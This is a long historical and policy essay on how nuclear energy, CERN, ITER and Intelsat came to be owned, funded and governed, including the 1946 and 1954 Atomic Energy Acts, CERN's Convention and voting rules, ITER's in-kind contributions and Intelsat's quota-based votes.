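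The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted Britain's access to nuclear secrets much as it restricted the Soviet Union's. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Close cooperation on weapons resumed in 1958, after Congress amended the law. By then Britain had little need of American secrets to become a nuclear power.

### The plan for an international owner

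While Congress debated a national monopoly, the State Department worked on an international one. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a small group of consultants to propose a way to control atomic energy worldwide. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the consultants. The group included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and Chester Barnard, the president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company.

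Their report of March 1946, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, starts from the fact that atomic power and atomic bombs need much the same materials and plants. The consultants thought a treaty would fail if it let each country own these and relied on inspectors to make sure that nobody built a bomb. Inspectors would have to work out what a plant's owners intended to do with its output, and a government that intended to cheat would have ample opportunity to mislead them.

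They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or control the dangerous activities: uranium and thorium mines, enrichment plants, and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries and companies could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. This would make inspection easier, because anyone else enriching uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would alert the others without gaining a decisive lead.

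The report's case for this plan rests mostly on physics, and Oppenheimer did much of the writing. The experience of Lilienthal and Barnard may therefore have shaped the plan less than its resemblance to a public utility for the whole world suggests.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented an American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the international authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but added two points that the report had deliberately left out. It set out penalties for violations such as illegally owning a bomb, and it removed the great powers' Security Council veto over those penalties so that the Soviet Union could not protect itself from them.

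The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Baruch proposed that the United States give up its bombs in stages, each after another part of the control system was in place. The Soviet government wanted the weapons banned first. Gosling reports that it argued no negotiation could be fair while one side could use an atomic monopoly to coerce the others. American officials, facing Soviet troops in eastern Europe while their own army shrank rapidly, would not surrender the bomb in return for a promise.

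Neither side changed its position in six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved it, because the two sides would still have disagreed about which step came first, and Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb.

Lilienthal's group feared the bomb, and for that reason wanted no single state to control the means of making it. People who see a technology as a weapon therefore do not always want their own state to hold it. Hatz observes that nuclear history made drastic proposals respectable, and this was already true in the 1940s. Which proposals survived then depended on power and distrust between the two governments.

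### Atoms for Peace

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and its first hydrogen device in August 1953. That December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, President Eisenhower described the horror of nuclear war and then said that the same force "can be developed into a great boon". He proposed that governments give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in power generation, medicine and farming.

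American officials promoted atomic power stations less to meet demand for electricity than to avoid falling behind Britain and, above all, the Soviet Union. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that forecasts of energy demand showed no immediate need for the stations. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won. Officials also wanted to show that atomic technology had uses other than destroying cities.

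The reframing of the atom as a public service therefore owed a good deal to the rivalry that had justified the weapons programme. This supports the competing explanation, that officials describe a technology differently once their interests change. Companies had interests too, and at hearings in 1953 their representatives told the Joint Committee that they could make no industrial progress until the government relaxed its limits on technical data.

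The agency that Eisenhower proposed was founded in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a treaty organisation based in Vienna. It was far weaker than the authority in the Baruch Plan. National governments and companies kept their mines, plants and reactors, and the nuclear powers kept their bombs. The agency helped countries to use atomic energy and inspected materials that governments had placed under its safeguards, to ensure that they were not used in weapons. It relied on inspection without ownership, an arrangement that Lilienthal's group had rejected. It never became the large international fuel bank that Eisenhower had described in his speech.

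### Private reactors

In August 1954, the U.S. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which opened by stating that atomic energy has "peaceful as well as military purposes". Companies could now own reactors and, with permission, see the data they needed to design them. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies.

A company that wanted to build a reactor went through two steps, as Walker and Wellock explain. It first applied for a construction permit with an analysis of the plant's safety. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the application, and then the commissioners decided. The company could get a permit before finishing the design if it gave "reasonable assurance" that it could run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. After building the plant, it had to show that everything met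 the safety requirements before it could load fuel.

Two-step licensing let construction start while engineers were still working on open questions, such as how steel would hold up inside a reactor. It also meant that the AEC would discover some problems only after a company had spent most of its money, when refusing a licence would be very expensive. Officials knew this was debatable, but they saw no other way to develop atomic power quickly.

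Few companies hurried to apply. Coal and oil plants were cheaper, and the engineering of reactors was uncertain. The bias towards capital that Averch and Johnson later described should still have made reactors attractive, because they cost a lot to build and relatively little to fuel. In 1955 the AEC began to offer research in its own laboratories, subsidies for companies' own research, and seven years' free use of the government's fuel. By August five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants.

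Several Democrats on the Joint Committee found this too slow. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore introduced a bill to have the AEC itself build six pilot plants, each with a different design. Supporters said the country was losing the race to Britain and the Soviet Union. Opponents denied that it was losing and said private industry would move faster. Congress narrowly rejected the bill. Both sides agreed that atomic power was a useful industry and an international race, but they split over who should own the plants according to their positions in the old argument over public and private electricity.

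### A limit on liability

Companies also worried about a catastrophic accident. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that accidents were possible no matter how careful the industry was. A large one could ruin a utility and the firms that supplied its reactor. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million of liability per plant.

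In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped liability for an accident at a large power reactor at $560 million. The reactor's owner had to buy all the private insurance available, which was $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. If an accident caused $1 billion of damage, the victims would have no legal claim on the company for the remaining $440 million, though Congress could choose to vote them more money.

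The government's cover cost $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat that the reactor could produce. For a plant that could produce 600,000 kilowatts of heat, $500 million of protection would have cost $18,000 a year.

In the same year, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in a study for the AEC that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The cap was 8 percent of the estimated property damage. The laboratory also considered such an accident extremely unlikely. Supporters could reasonably answer that without the Act there would be no industry, and a bankrupt utility could not have paid billions in compensation either. Congress intended the arrangement to last ten years and has repeatedly extended it, though later versions raised the limit and made reactor owners pay much more of the cost.

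The private nuclear industry began with fuel, research and insurance provided by the state. A state that wants companies to take over a technology it built as a weapon may have to subsidise them.

### One commission with two duties

The 1954 Act required the AEC to encourage the nuclear industry and to protect the public from it, while the agency continued to make weapons. Walker and Wellock consider these duties incompatible within a single agency, and argue that the AEC put its military and promotional work first.

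This could happen without carelessness or corruption because officials depended on companies volunteering to build reactors, and every safety requirement made building them more expensive. Officials also had little operating experience from which to judge which requirements were essential. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new technology at birth.

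An early dispute showed how this could affect a decision. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fissionable material than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC's own panel of safety experts had reservations about the design, but the commissioners granted a construction permit anyway, which infuriated the Joint Committee. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was injured.

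Congress had already made the industry's growth part of the AEC's job, so the industry did not have to win the agency over, as it would have in regulatory capture in the usual sense.

During the 1960s a growing number of critics said that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment were too weak. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters probably had little use by then for a regulator whose assurances so many people distrusted. Congress abolished the AEC that year in the Energy Reorganization Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety on 19 January 1975, and a separate agency took over reactor research and weapons. In 1977 that agency became part of the new Department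 of Energy.

### What remained of the weapons programme

The four arrangements gave different answers to the six questions:

| Question | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | AEC under the 1946 Act | International authority proposed in 1946 | Civilian power under the 1954 Act, to 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The federal government | The federal government | The authority, for mines and dangerous plants | Mostly companies, with government fuel until the 1960s |
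| Who pays? | Taxpayers, through hidden army items | Taxpayers | Member governments, at least at first | Investors and customers, with public subsidies |
| Who decides? | Groves, Stimson and the president | Five civilian commissioners and the president | The authority's governing board | Company managers, within AEC licences |
| Who checks the deciders? | A few congressional leaders, in part | The Joint Committee | The United Nations | The AEC, the Joint Committee and the courts |
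| Who may know how it works? | People with clearance, each for their own task | People with clearance | The authority, and the public by stages | Companies and much of the public, for reactors |
| Who gets the benefits? | The United States, as military advantage | Mainly the United States, as military advantage | All member countries | Companies and their customers |

The reframing applied only to reactors. For power stations, ownership, funding and technical data moved towards the infrastructure pattern, and in 1964 Congress also allowed companies to own nuclear fuel. The weapons programme kept the old pattern. The government still owns its laboratories and factories, contractors still run them, and a civilian department still makes the bombs, as McMahon wanted.

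The secrecy rules also lasted. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* is still in force, with amendments up to July 2024, and its 1998 text keeps both the category of restricted data and a special chapter on patents. The AEC moved a great deal of reactor data out of the category, but information about weapons remains secret unless an official releases it. This rule applies even to the army's 36-volume history of the Manhattan Project. The government has since put the history online, but according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* page, parts of about a third of the volumes are still classified.

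## CERN, a laboratory shared by governments

In 1953, twelve European governments signed a treaty to create a nuclear laboratory that would have to publish its results. At the time, most American data on atomic energy were still secret by default. The treaty came into force on 29 September 1954. The laboratory, on the edge of Geneva, is still called CERN, the French initials of the council that planned it. It is used for research in high-energy physics, in which machines called accelerators drive protons and other particles to very high speeds and physicists record what comes out when the particles collide.

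### Why governments wanted to share a laboratory

After the war, European physics was short of money and equipment, and many of its best researchers were leaving for the United States. Accelerators were also becoming too expensive for any single European country. According to CERN, the French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal for a European laboratory in December 1949. One of the French founders recalled in CERN Courier that he and Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy, began visiting the main research centres early in 1950. Physicists in Italy, Denmark and Switzerland liked the idea, but there was less enthusiasm in other capitals.

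In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi put a resolution to a UNESCO conference calling for regional laboratories whose members would pool their money. Krige (2004), in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, reports that the State Department had authorised the resolution, and that leading European physicists later called Rabi the father of the laboratory. Schopper (2005), in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, objects that Rabi essentially summed up earlier European efforts.

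Schopper, a former director general of CERN, is probably right about where the idea came from, but Rabi's request for a European physics laboratory also mattered because he was an American delegate. European governments still associated nuclear physics with bombs and reactors, and American law had cut even Britain off from that work. Rabi's request allowed these governments to infer that Washington would not obstruct such a laboratory.

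Krige finds several American interests behind the offer. American scientists relied on basic research done elsewhere, and the director of the National Science Foundation said the United States had perfected radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin from foreign discoveries. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work, so it was convenient to have Europeans carry on with unclassified research. An open laboratory would also let American visitors discreetly find out what Soviet scientists could do. Krige admits that this may sound conspiratorial.

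The diplomats' main concern was Germany. After the war the Allies had prohibited applied nuclear physics and reactor construction there, and in 1948 the American military government refused scientists in Göttingen permission for a new electron accelerator. By 1950 the American government wanted a strong West Germany as a barrier to communism, provided that European institutions restrained it. A month before Rabi's speech, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed putting coal and steel production under supranational control. A shared laboratory would do something similar for physics by letting German scientists work again, but only on non-military research. The British delegation suggested using money from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery, but Rabi asked for it at the plan's Paris office without success.

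Krige examines CERN's founding through American foreign policy, so his account gives more weight to the US government than to the physicists who wanted an accelerator, but it still shows that a government can support a science project for strategic reasons.

### Choosing a subject that governments could share

Rabi's model was Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which nine universities had set up together. Brookhaven had an accelerator and a research reactor, and many Europeans assumed the new laboratory would have both.

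Rabi was firmly against a reactor. He thought its association with atomic power would set national interests against the common project, since each government would want to protect its own dealings with the United States. He wanted to copy Brookhaven's organisation, with governments in place of universities, but not its reactor.

The founders discussed a shared reactor and rejected it because of conflicting interests, as the rival explanation predicts. They also did not start from a settled view that their subject was pure science. In the late 1940s high-energy physics was not yet a separate field from nuclear research, and choosing accelerators over reactors helped to separate the two. The founders chose the part of the technology that would fit the framing they needed.

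The Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed that countries share the dangerous activities, but CERN's founders left those to national governments. Their laboratory was much easier to agree on than the report's plan, and it did nothing to control nuclear weapons.

### The Convention

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. CERN must have no concern with military requirements, and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The duty to publish applies only to the laboratory. Member governments must help with the exchange of scientific information, but may withhold anything they consider sensitive for their security.

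Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council, which sets policy, approves programmes and appoints the director general. Every state has one vote, unless it is about two years behind on its payments. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a new accelerator needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member needs the votes of all of them.

Contributions, by contrast, are very unequal, because the Convention ties them to each country's average net national income over three years. The original text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), capped any member's share of the basic programme at 25 percent. Britain and France each started at 23.84 percent, West Germany at 17.70 percent and Greece at 0.97 percent. Since a 1971 amendment, the Council has been able to set the cap itself.

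CERN now has 25 member states, including Israel, and ten associate members, among them India, Brazil and Ukraine. For 2026, CERN asks the full members for 1,232.1 million Swiss francs. A member's bill is its percentage share of that total:

- Germany, the largest contributor: 20.44 percent × 1,232.1 million = 251.9 million francs
- Estonia, the smallest: 0.168 percent × 1,232.1 million = 2.07 million francs

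Germany pays about 121 times as much as Estonia, but each has one vote on the Council. The Council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the states voting, which is 17 if all 25 vote. In theory, the 17 smallest contributors could pass a budget while paying less than 23 percent of it.

The large contributors have some protection in the Finance Committee, which examines proposals before the Council does. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026), the committee could recommend that report only with the support of a majority of the states voting, and only if those in favour paid at least 51 percent of all contributions. On the 2026 figures, Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58 percent, so they could jointly block such a recommendation. The Council could still approve the report by a simple majority. This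 is a mild form of weighted voting, in which members have unequal votes, and Intelsat used a much stronger form.

Under the Convention, the director general and the staff may not take instructions from any government. Their independence also depends on CERN's legal status. CERN has legal personality in every member state, so it can sign contracts and own property in its own name. The Convention leaves CERN's privileges and immunities to separate agreements with each government. The agreements with the two host states matter most, since a host could otherwise put pressure on the laboratory through its courts and officials. Switzerland signed one in 1955 and France, where much of the site now lies, signed one in 1965.

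A member could give notice to leave once the Convention had been in force for seven years. CERN's *Member states* dates Yugoslavia's departure to 29 September 1961, seven years to the day after the Convention took effect. Spain also left, and rejoined in 1983.

### Experiments that CERN does not command

CERN's staff build and run the accelerators, but most of the people who do experiments with them are employed and paid by universities and national laboratories. These institutes form collaborations that divide up the work of building and running a particle detector. A memorandum of understanding records what each institute will contribute.

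ATLAS is one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator. Its incoming head in late 2024 was Stéphane Willocq of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, although the United States is not a member of CERN. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes an unusual contribution to CMS, another large experiment: more than a million brass shell casings from an old Soviet navy stock, which were made into detector parts.

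CERN does have power over the collaborations, because it controls the accelerator they depend on and the Convention puts visiting scientists under the director general's authority while they work at the laboratory. But the director general cannot assign work to a professor in Massachusetts or dismiss her. The collaborations also make some politically sensitive decisions themselves. In spring 2023 they stopped naming Russian institutes in the author lists of their papers, months before the Council voted to end cooperation with Russia.

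At CERN, governments therefore decide which accelerators to build and how much to spend, while scientists mostly decide how to use the accelerators.

### The break with Russia

Russia was never a member of CERN. Its institutes cooperated with CERN under agreements that began in 1967, and this cooperation continued through more than two decades of the Cold War. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

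The Council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 it decided to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. The agreements ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice (CERN, 2023). Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November.

The decision applied to institutes, so Russian citizens could stay if they worked for an institute elsewhere. About 90 scientists found new posts in Europe or the United States. Priority went to those who could not safely go home or who would be hard to replace on the experiments. Just before the break, blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported that fewer than 350 scientists, most of them living outside Geneva, were still attached to Russian institutes. Around 100 doctoral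 students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

Replacing Russia's contributions will cost CERN and its partners 2.3 million francs a year to run the experiments, and another 50 million over time for equipment that Russia had promised. These sums are small compared with the members' yearly contributions. The loss of know-how is harder to measure, and CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, conceded that in some cases "science will suffer".

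CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries, but Russia supplies nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees. Existing work may continue, but no new joint projects may start and only scientists already involved may take part. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) adds that each organisation lost its observer status at the other and that they cancelled their joint conferences.

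Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, objects that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for obtaining items for the Russian military. Defenders of the agreement want to keep a channel open for after the war. Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who now works in Hamburg, worries that students may turn to China or use their skills for Russian military aims. Hryn'ova's objection is hard to answer if one judges the agreement by its partner, because JINR's budget and workforce make it Russian in most ways that matter. Glazov's concern is mostly about students who were too young to have chosen the institute's partners.

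CERN's break with Russia ended Russian institutes' role in producing results and their access to data, but CERN must still publish its results, so physicists in Moscow can read the papers. The break was legally simple because Russia was not a member state. The Convention allows the Council to remove a member for failing to fulfil its obligations, but has no separate provision for a member that starts a war.

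### The fusion laboratory that CERN declined

Four years after CERN opened, its managers considered nuclear fusion, which had obvious commercial and military value. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied it in secret alongside the hydrogen bomb, and in 1958 they declassified part of the work.

CERN was interested in fusion because its engineers would soon finish their main accelerator, and research on plasma, the hot ionised gas in which fusion takes place, might keep them in Geneva. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) describes how CERN's management proposed a joint study with Euratom, a new atomic energy organisation of six European states, not including Britain.

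The physicist Patrick Blackett, who advised CERN for Britain, argued that fusion went beyond basic research and might cause disputes over patents. In June 1958 the British delegation persuaded the Council to limit the study to a survey, with Euratom as an observer. In private a British adviser, H. L. Verry, wrote that others might see this as "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest". A week after the Council's decision, Britain signed the agreement that renewed its nuclear weapons cooperation with the United States. It then built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, and hired John Adams, the accelerator expert who had led CERN's study, to direct it.

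In 1959 CERN's leaders advised the Council to stay out of a field with commercial and strategic significance, and CERN went back to accelerators. The historian Dominique Pestre, whose earlier account Hof builds on, treats this as a return to the laboratory's original mandate.

This is unusually good evidence about the limits of the pattern, because the main change was the subject, while the governments, the Council and many of the scientists were the same ones that had made CERN work. The Convention's wording gave the British delegates a respectable argument, but their letters suggest they mainly wanted to protect a national lead.

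Scandinavian physicists also feared that fusion would take money from high-energy physics, and researchers understood plasma too poorly to know which machine to build. A shared fusion laboratory might therefore have failed to get started even if nobody had expected to profit from fusion.

### ITER and the prospect of industry

Governments eventually agreed to build a fusion machine together. ITER, under construction in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), Europe pays almost half of the construction cost as host. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally, at about 9 percent each.

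The members make most of these contributions in kind, as finished components. If they had paid cash and let ITER buy from the best supplier, their own companies might not have learned how to build a fusion reactor. In July 2026, a South Korean vice-minister said the project had given his country advanced manufacturing techniques, according to CafeF's *Sau 30 tiếng, bộ phận nặng 1.400 tấn yên vị thành công* (2026).

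The steel vessel that will hold the plasma has nine sectors. South Korea made four, and a group of European companies led by Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto made the other five. OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026) reports that the European share took 16 years and more than two million hours of work, and that the last sector reached the site on 2 October 2026.

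Contributions in kind also make the total cost hard to know. ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* acknowledges that governments do not have to publish what they spent on most components. BNN Bloomberg (2024) put the original estimate of ITER's cost at about $5 billion and the 2024 budget at more than $22 billion.

In July 2024 ITER presented a new schedule that would cost it an extra €5 billion. Under the previous plan, from 2016, first plasma was scheduled for 2025, while the new one starts research in 2034. The nine-year gap overstates the delay, because the 2025 plasma would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine. Later milestones slipped less, with full magnetic energy moving from 2033 to 2036 and the first use of deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a working reactor, from 2035 to 2039.

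| Question | CERN, 2026 | ITER, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | A treaty organisation of 25 states | A treaty organisation of seven members |
| Who pays? | Member governments, in proportion to national income | Member governments, mostly in components |
| Who decides? | A council with one vote per state, and collaborations for their own experiments | A council of the members |
| Who checks the deciders? | Member governments, auditors and other scientists | Member governments |
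| Who may know how it works? | Anyone who reads the published results | The members, and private fusion companies in part |
| Who gets the benefits? | Researchers first, with some contracts for members' industries | Members' industries now, and electricity users if fusion works |

ITER attributes the delay to the pandemic, components that nobody had made before, poor quality in design and manufacturing, and optimistic planning. Much of this reflects the difficulty of the engineering. CERN's ATLAS detector contains a record-setting magnet whose cold parts weigh 370 tonnes, while ITER's largest magnet system weighs more than 6,000 tonnes and stores almost 40 times as much energy. Some of the faults were ordinary. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) describes cracks in cooling pipes, caused by mechanical stress together with chlorine left over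 from silver plating, a mistake that a purely national project could also have made. ITER had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lift an installed module back out of the pit.

But ITER drew up that list of causes itself, and its managers have little to gain from blaming the way their seven funders divide the work. A buyer who cared only about price and speed would be unlikely to order one vessel from two continents. 24 Kanal's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* lists repairs among the causes of delay, including three years of work to correct the edges where the sectors join. Sectors from a single factory might have needed the same repairs, so this is only weak evidence that dividing the manufacturing caused delays.

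CERN's members also want industrial benefits. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* compares each country's share of supply contracts with its share of the budget. A country that pays 10 percent of the budget and wins 8 percent of the contracts has a return of 0.8, which CERN classes as "poorly balanced". But CERN collects the money before it places orders, so a government's wish for contracts doesn't determine in advance who will build a critical part.

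The prospect of commercial use therefore seems to explain ITER's organisation better than it explains the delays. It gave governments a reason to insist on making components themselves, which probably added some cost and time to a machine that would have been late anyway. Assembly has since sped up under the same division of work. On 28 July 2026 crews lowered the sixth of the nine vessel modules into place almost six months early, and they now expect to install the last in mid-2027.

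## Intelsat, a satellite network owned by its users

Intelsat, founded in 1964, supplied telephone circuits and television links between continents. Its owners were mostly the post offices and telephone companies that used them. Like ITER's members, the countries that founded Intelsat wanted work for their own companies, but they paid in cash and let an American firm, Comsat, do most of the buying.

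### The argument over who should own the satellites

President Eisenhower's last budget had no money for research on communications satellites. His administration expected a private company, almost certainly AT&T, to spend $10 million on it. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of Kennedy's Space Council, told the COMSAT History Project that this would have given one company a monopoly with no provision for regulating it. In March 1961 he recommended that the government pay for the research, and in May Kennedy asked Congress for another $50 million.

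Ownership was harder to settle. The Defense Department wanted a private owner for speed, while the Justice and State Departments wanted a public one. According to Forethought, the State Department also thought public ownership would look better abroad. NASA and the FCC recommended that only communications carriers own the system, which would have favoured AT&T, by far the largest carrier.

Welsh remembered less conflict. He brought ten agencies together that summer and recalled "no real argument", although one meeting lasted five hours. He said Defense and State were "quite satisfied" with the resulting bill. Both versions can be true if the departments began with different preferences and then accepted a compromise. But Welsh wrote the bill, so he had some reason to remember agreement.

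He invited the State Department because the system would be international and the Justice Department because of the monopoly problem, but it never occurred to him to invite the Commerce Department, although the group was designing a business. This is modest evidence that a framing can narrow who takes part in a decision. The framing did not narrow the choice of owner much, since officials considered AT&T, a group of carriers, a mixed company and the government. They dropped government ownership partly because they knew Congress would reject it.

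### A private company with a public mandate

The administration's bill had two kinds of opponent in Congress. Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma introduced a rival bill under which only carriers could own the company, buying $1 million shares in proportion to their business. Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon wanted government ownership. Eleanor Roosevelt took a similar view in a newspaper column (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1962), warning that private control would let a few large corporations, dominated by AT&T, direct research in space. She also reported an argument for waiting a year or so, when people would know much more about which technical system was best.

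Neither side had many votes, and the Communications Satellite Act passed the House by 354 to 9 and the Senate by 66 to 11. Kennedy signed it on 31 August 1962. The Defense Department had hoped to avoid the delay of legislation, but even the private company needed an Act of Congress.

The Act authorised a company, soon known as Comsat, that would operate for profit and would not be a government agency. Its task was to build a commercial satellite system, alone or with foreign governments and businesses, and to sell channels to American carriers and other authorised users. The ownership rules, reproduced by Japan's space agency in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, were designed to keep AT&T from controlling it:

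- Carriers together could hold no more than half of the voting shares, and any other shareholder no more than 10 percent.
- The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent.
- No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could choose at most a fifth of the board.
- Carriers could not count Comsat's voting shares in the rate base that regulators used to set telephone prices.

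The three presidential directors were Senator Kerr's idea, according to Welsh, although they look like a condition the government set for allowing a private company. Welsh objected to them in his testimony because they made it less clear that the company was private, but as the president's representative he could hardly insist that the president appoint nobody. He never learned why Kerr, who favoured the carriers, wanted them.

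Welsh's group had proposed a price of $1,000 a share, to discourage people with little money from buying into a risky venture. Kennedy wanted ordinary Americans to be able to invest, and the Act set a maximum of $100. Comsat's first share sale, in June 1964, raised $200 million, and investors asked for more shares than it had to sell.

### The agreements of 1964

The United States had committed itself to an international system without consulting other countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc to get better terms, and the United States insisted that Canada, Japan and Australia join the talks as a counterweight.

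Leonard Jaffe had negotiated NASA's early satellite experiments with the Europeans. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Leonard Jaffe* (1985), he said the Europeans were "handed something on a silver platter", because a small investment bought them a share in technology the United States had paid to develop. He was also sure they disliked having an American majority and an American manager. They accepted both because the arrangement was interim and they could renegotiate it later.

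Two agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Governments signed the first. Each country's investor, either the government or a body it chose, signed the second. Most European countries chose their post and telegraph administrations, Japan chose the telephone company KDD, and the United States chose Comsat.

Each investor had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Forethought explains that the negotiators based the quotas on expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The system was expected to cost $200 million, so Britain, with 8.4 percent, had to pay $16.8 million, and the Vatican, with 0.05 percent, $100,000.

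Members also paid for the circuits they used. The charges covered running costs, repayment of the capital and a return on it, and the part for capital went back to members according to their quotas. Suppose this part came to $10 million in one year. Canada, with a quota of 3.75 percent, would receive $375,000. If it accounted for 5 percent of use, it would have paid $500,000 towards the same sum, and the difference of $125,000 would compensate members whose share of the investment exceeded their share of use.

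A committee governed the system, with seats for the larger investors and for groups of smaller ones whose combined quotas reached 1.5 percent. Comsat managed the system under the committee's direction. It drew up budgets, recommended the type of satellite and awarded contracts, but needed the committee's approval for any contract over $500,000.

Comsat had to look for the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread contracts among the members in rough proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. This rule did little for countries whose companies could not yet compete. *Communications Satellites*, an essay for NASA by the historian Whalen, names American companies as the builders of the first three generations of satellites, Hughes Aircraft for two and TRW for one.

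The rules on inventions were also narrower than the "free access" that Forethought describes. Members and their companies could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for equipment in Intelsat's own space system, and the rules excluded rocket technology. A French company, for example, could use what it learned to bid for the next Intelsat contract, but the rules gave it no right to use the same inventions in a French satellite.

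### Who could pass a decision

In Intelsat, votes were equal to the quotas, unlike at CERN, where every government has one vote however much it pays. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists the quotas in an annex to the second agreement.

| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0 |
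| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten other European members | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **100** |

The committee was supposed to aim for unanimity. If members could not agree, a simple majority decided ordinary matters, so Comsat could win a vote alone as long as enough other members were present.

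Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, among them the type of satellite, the budget, the charges, large contracts and launches. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. Nobody could reach that figure without the United States, since all the others together had 39. Comsat needed 12.5 votes from its partners, and some combinations were enough while others just missed:

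- Britain and France: 8.4 + 6.1 = 14.5, enough.
- France and West Germany: 6.1 + 6.1 = 12.2, not enough.
- Canada, Australia and Japan: 3.75 + 2.75 + 2.0 = 8.5, not enough.
- Canada, Australia, Japan and France: 8.5 + 6.1 = 14.6, enough.

If all the European members voted together, they could therefore block any of these decisions, though in some cases for only 60 days. If the committee had still not agreed by then on the type of satellite for the global system, or on a budget category, contract or launch needed for the first phases, the requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so Comsat could then overrule the whole of Europe, but only with the support of all three. The match is too exact to be an accident, and it shows why the Americans had wanted those three countries included.

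Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1 percent and says that it could never fall below 50.5 percent. Those two figures do not fit together. New members could take at most 17 percent, which left the founders with 83 percent of their original quotas:

- 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9
- 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6

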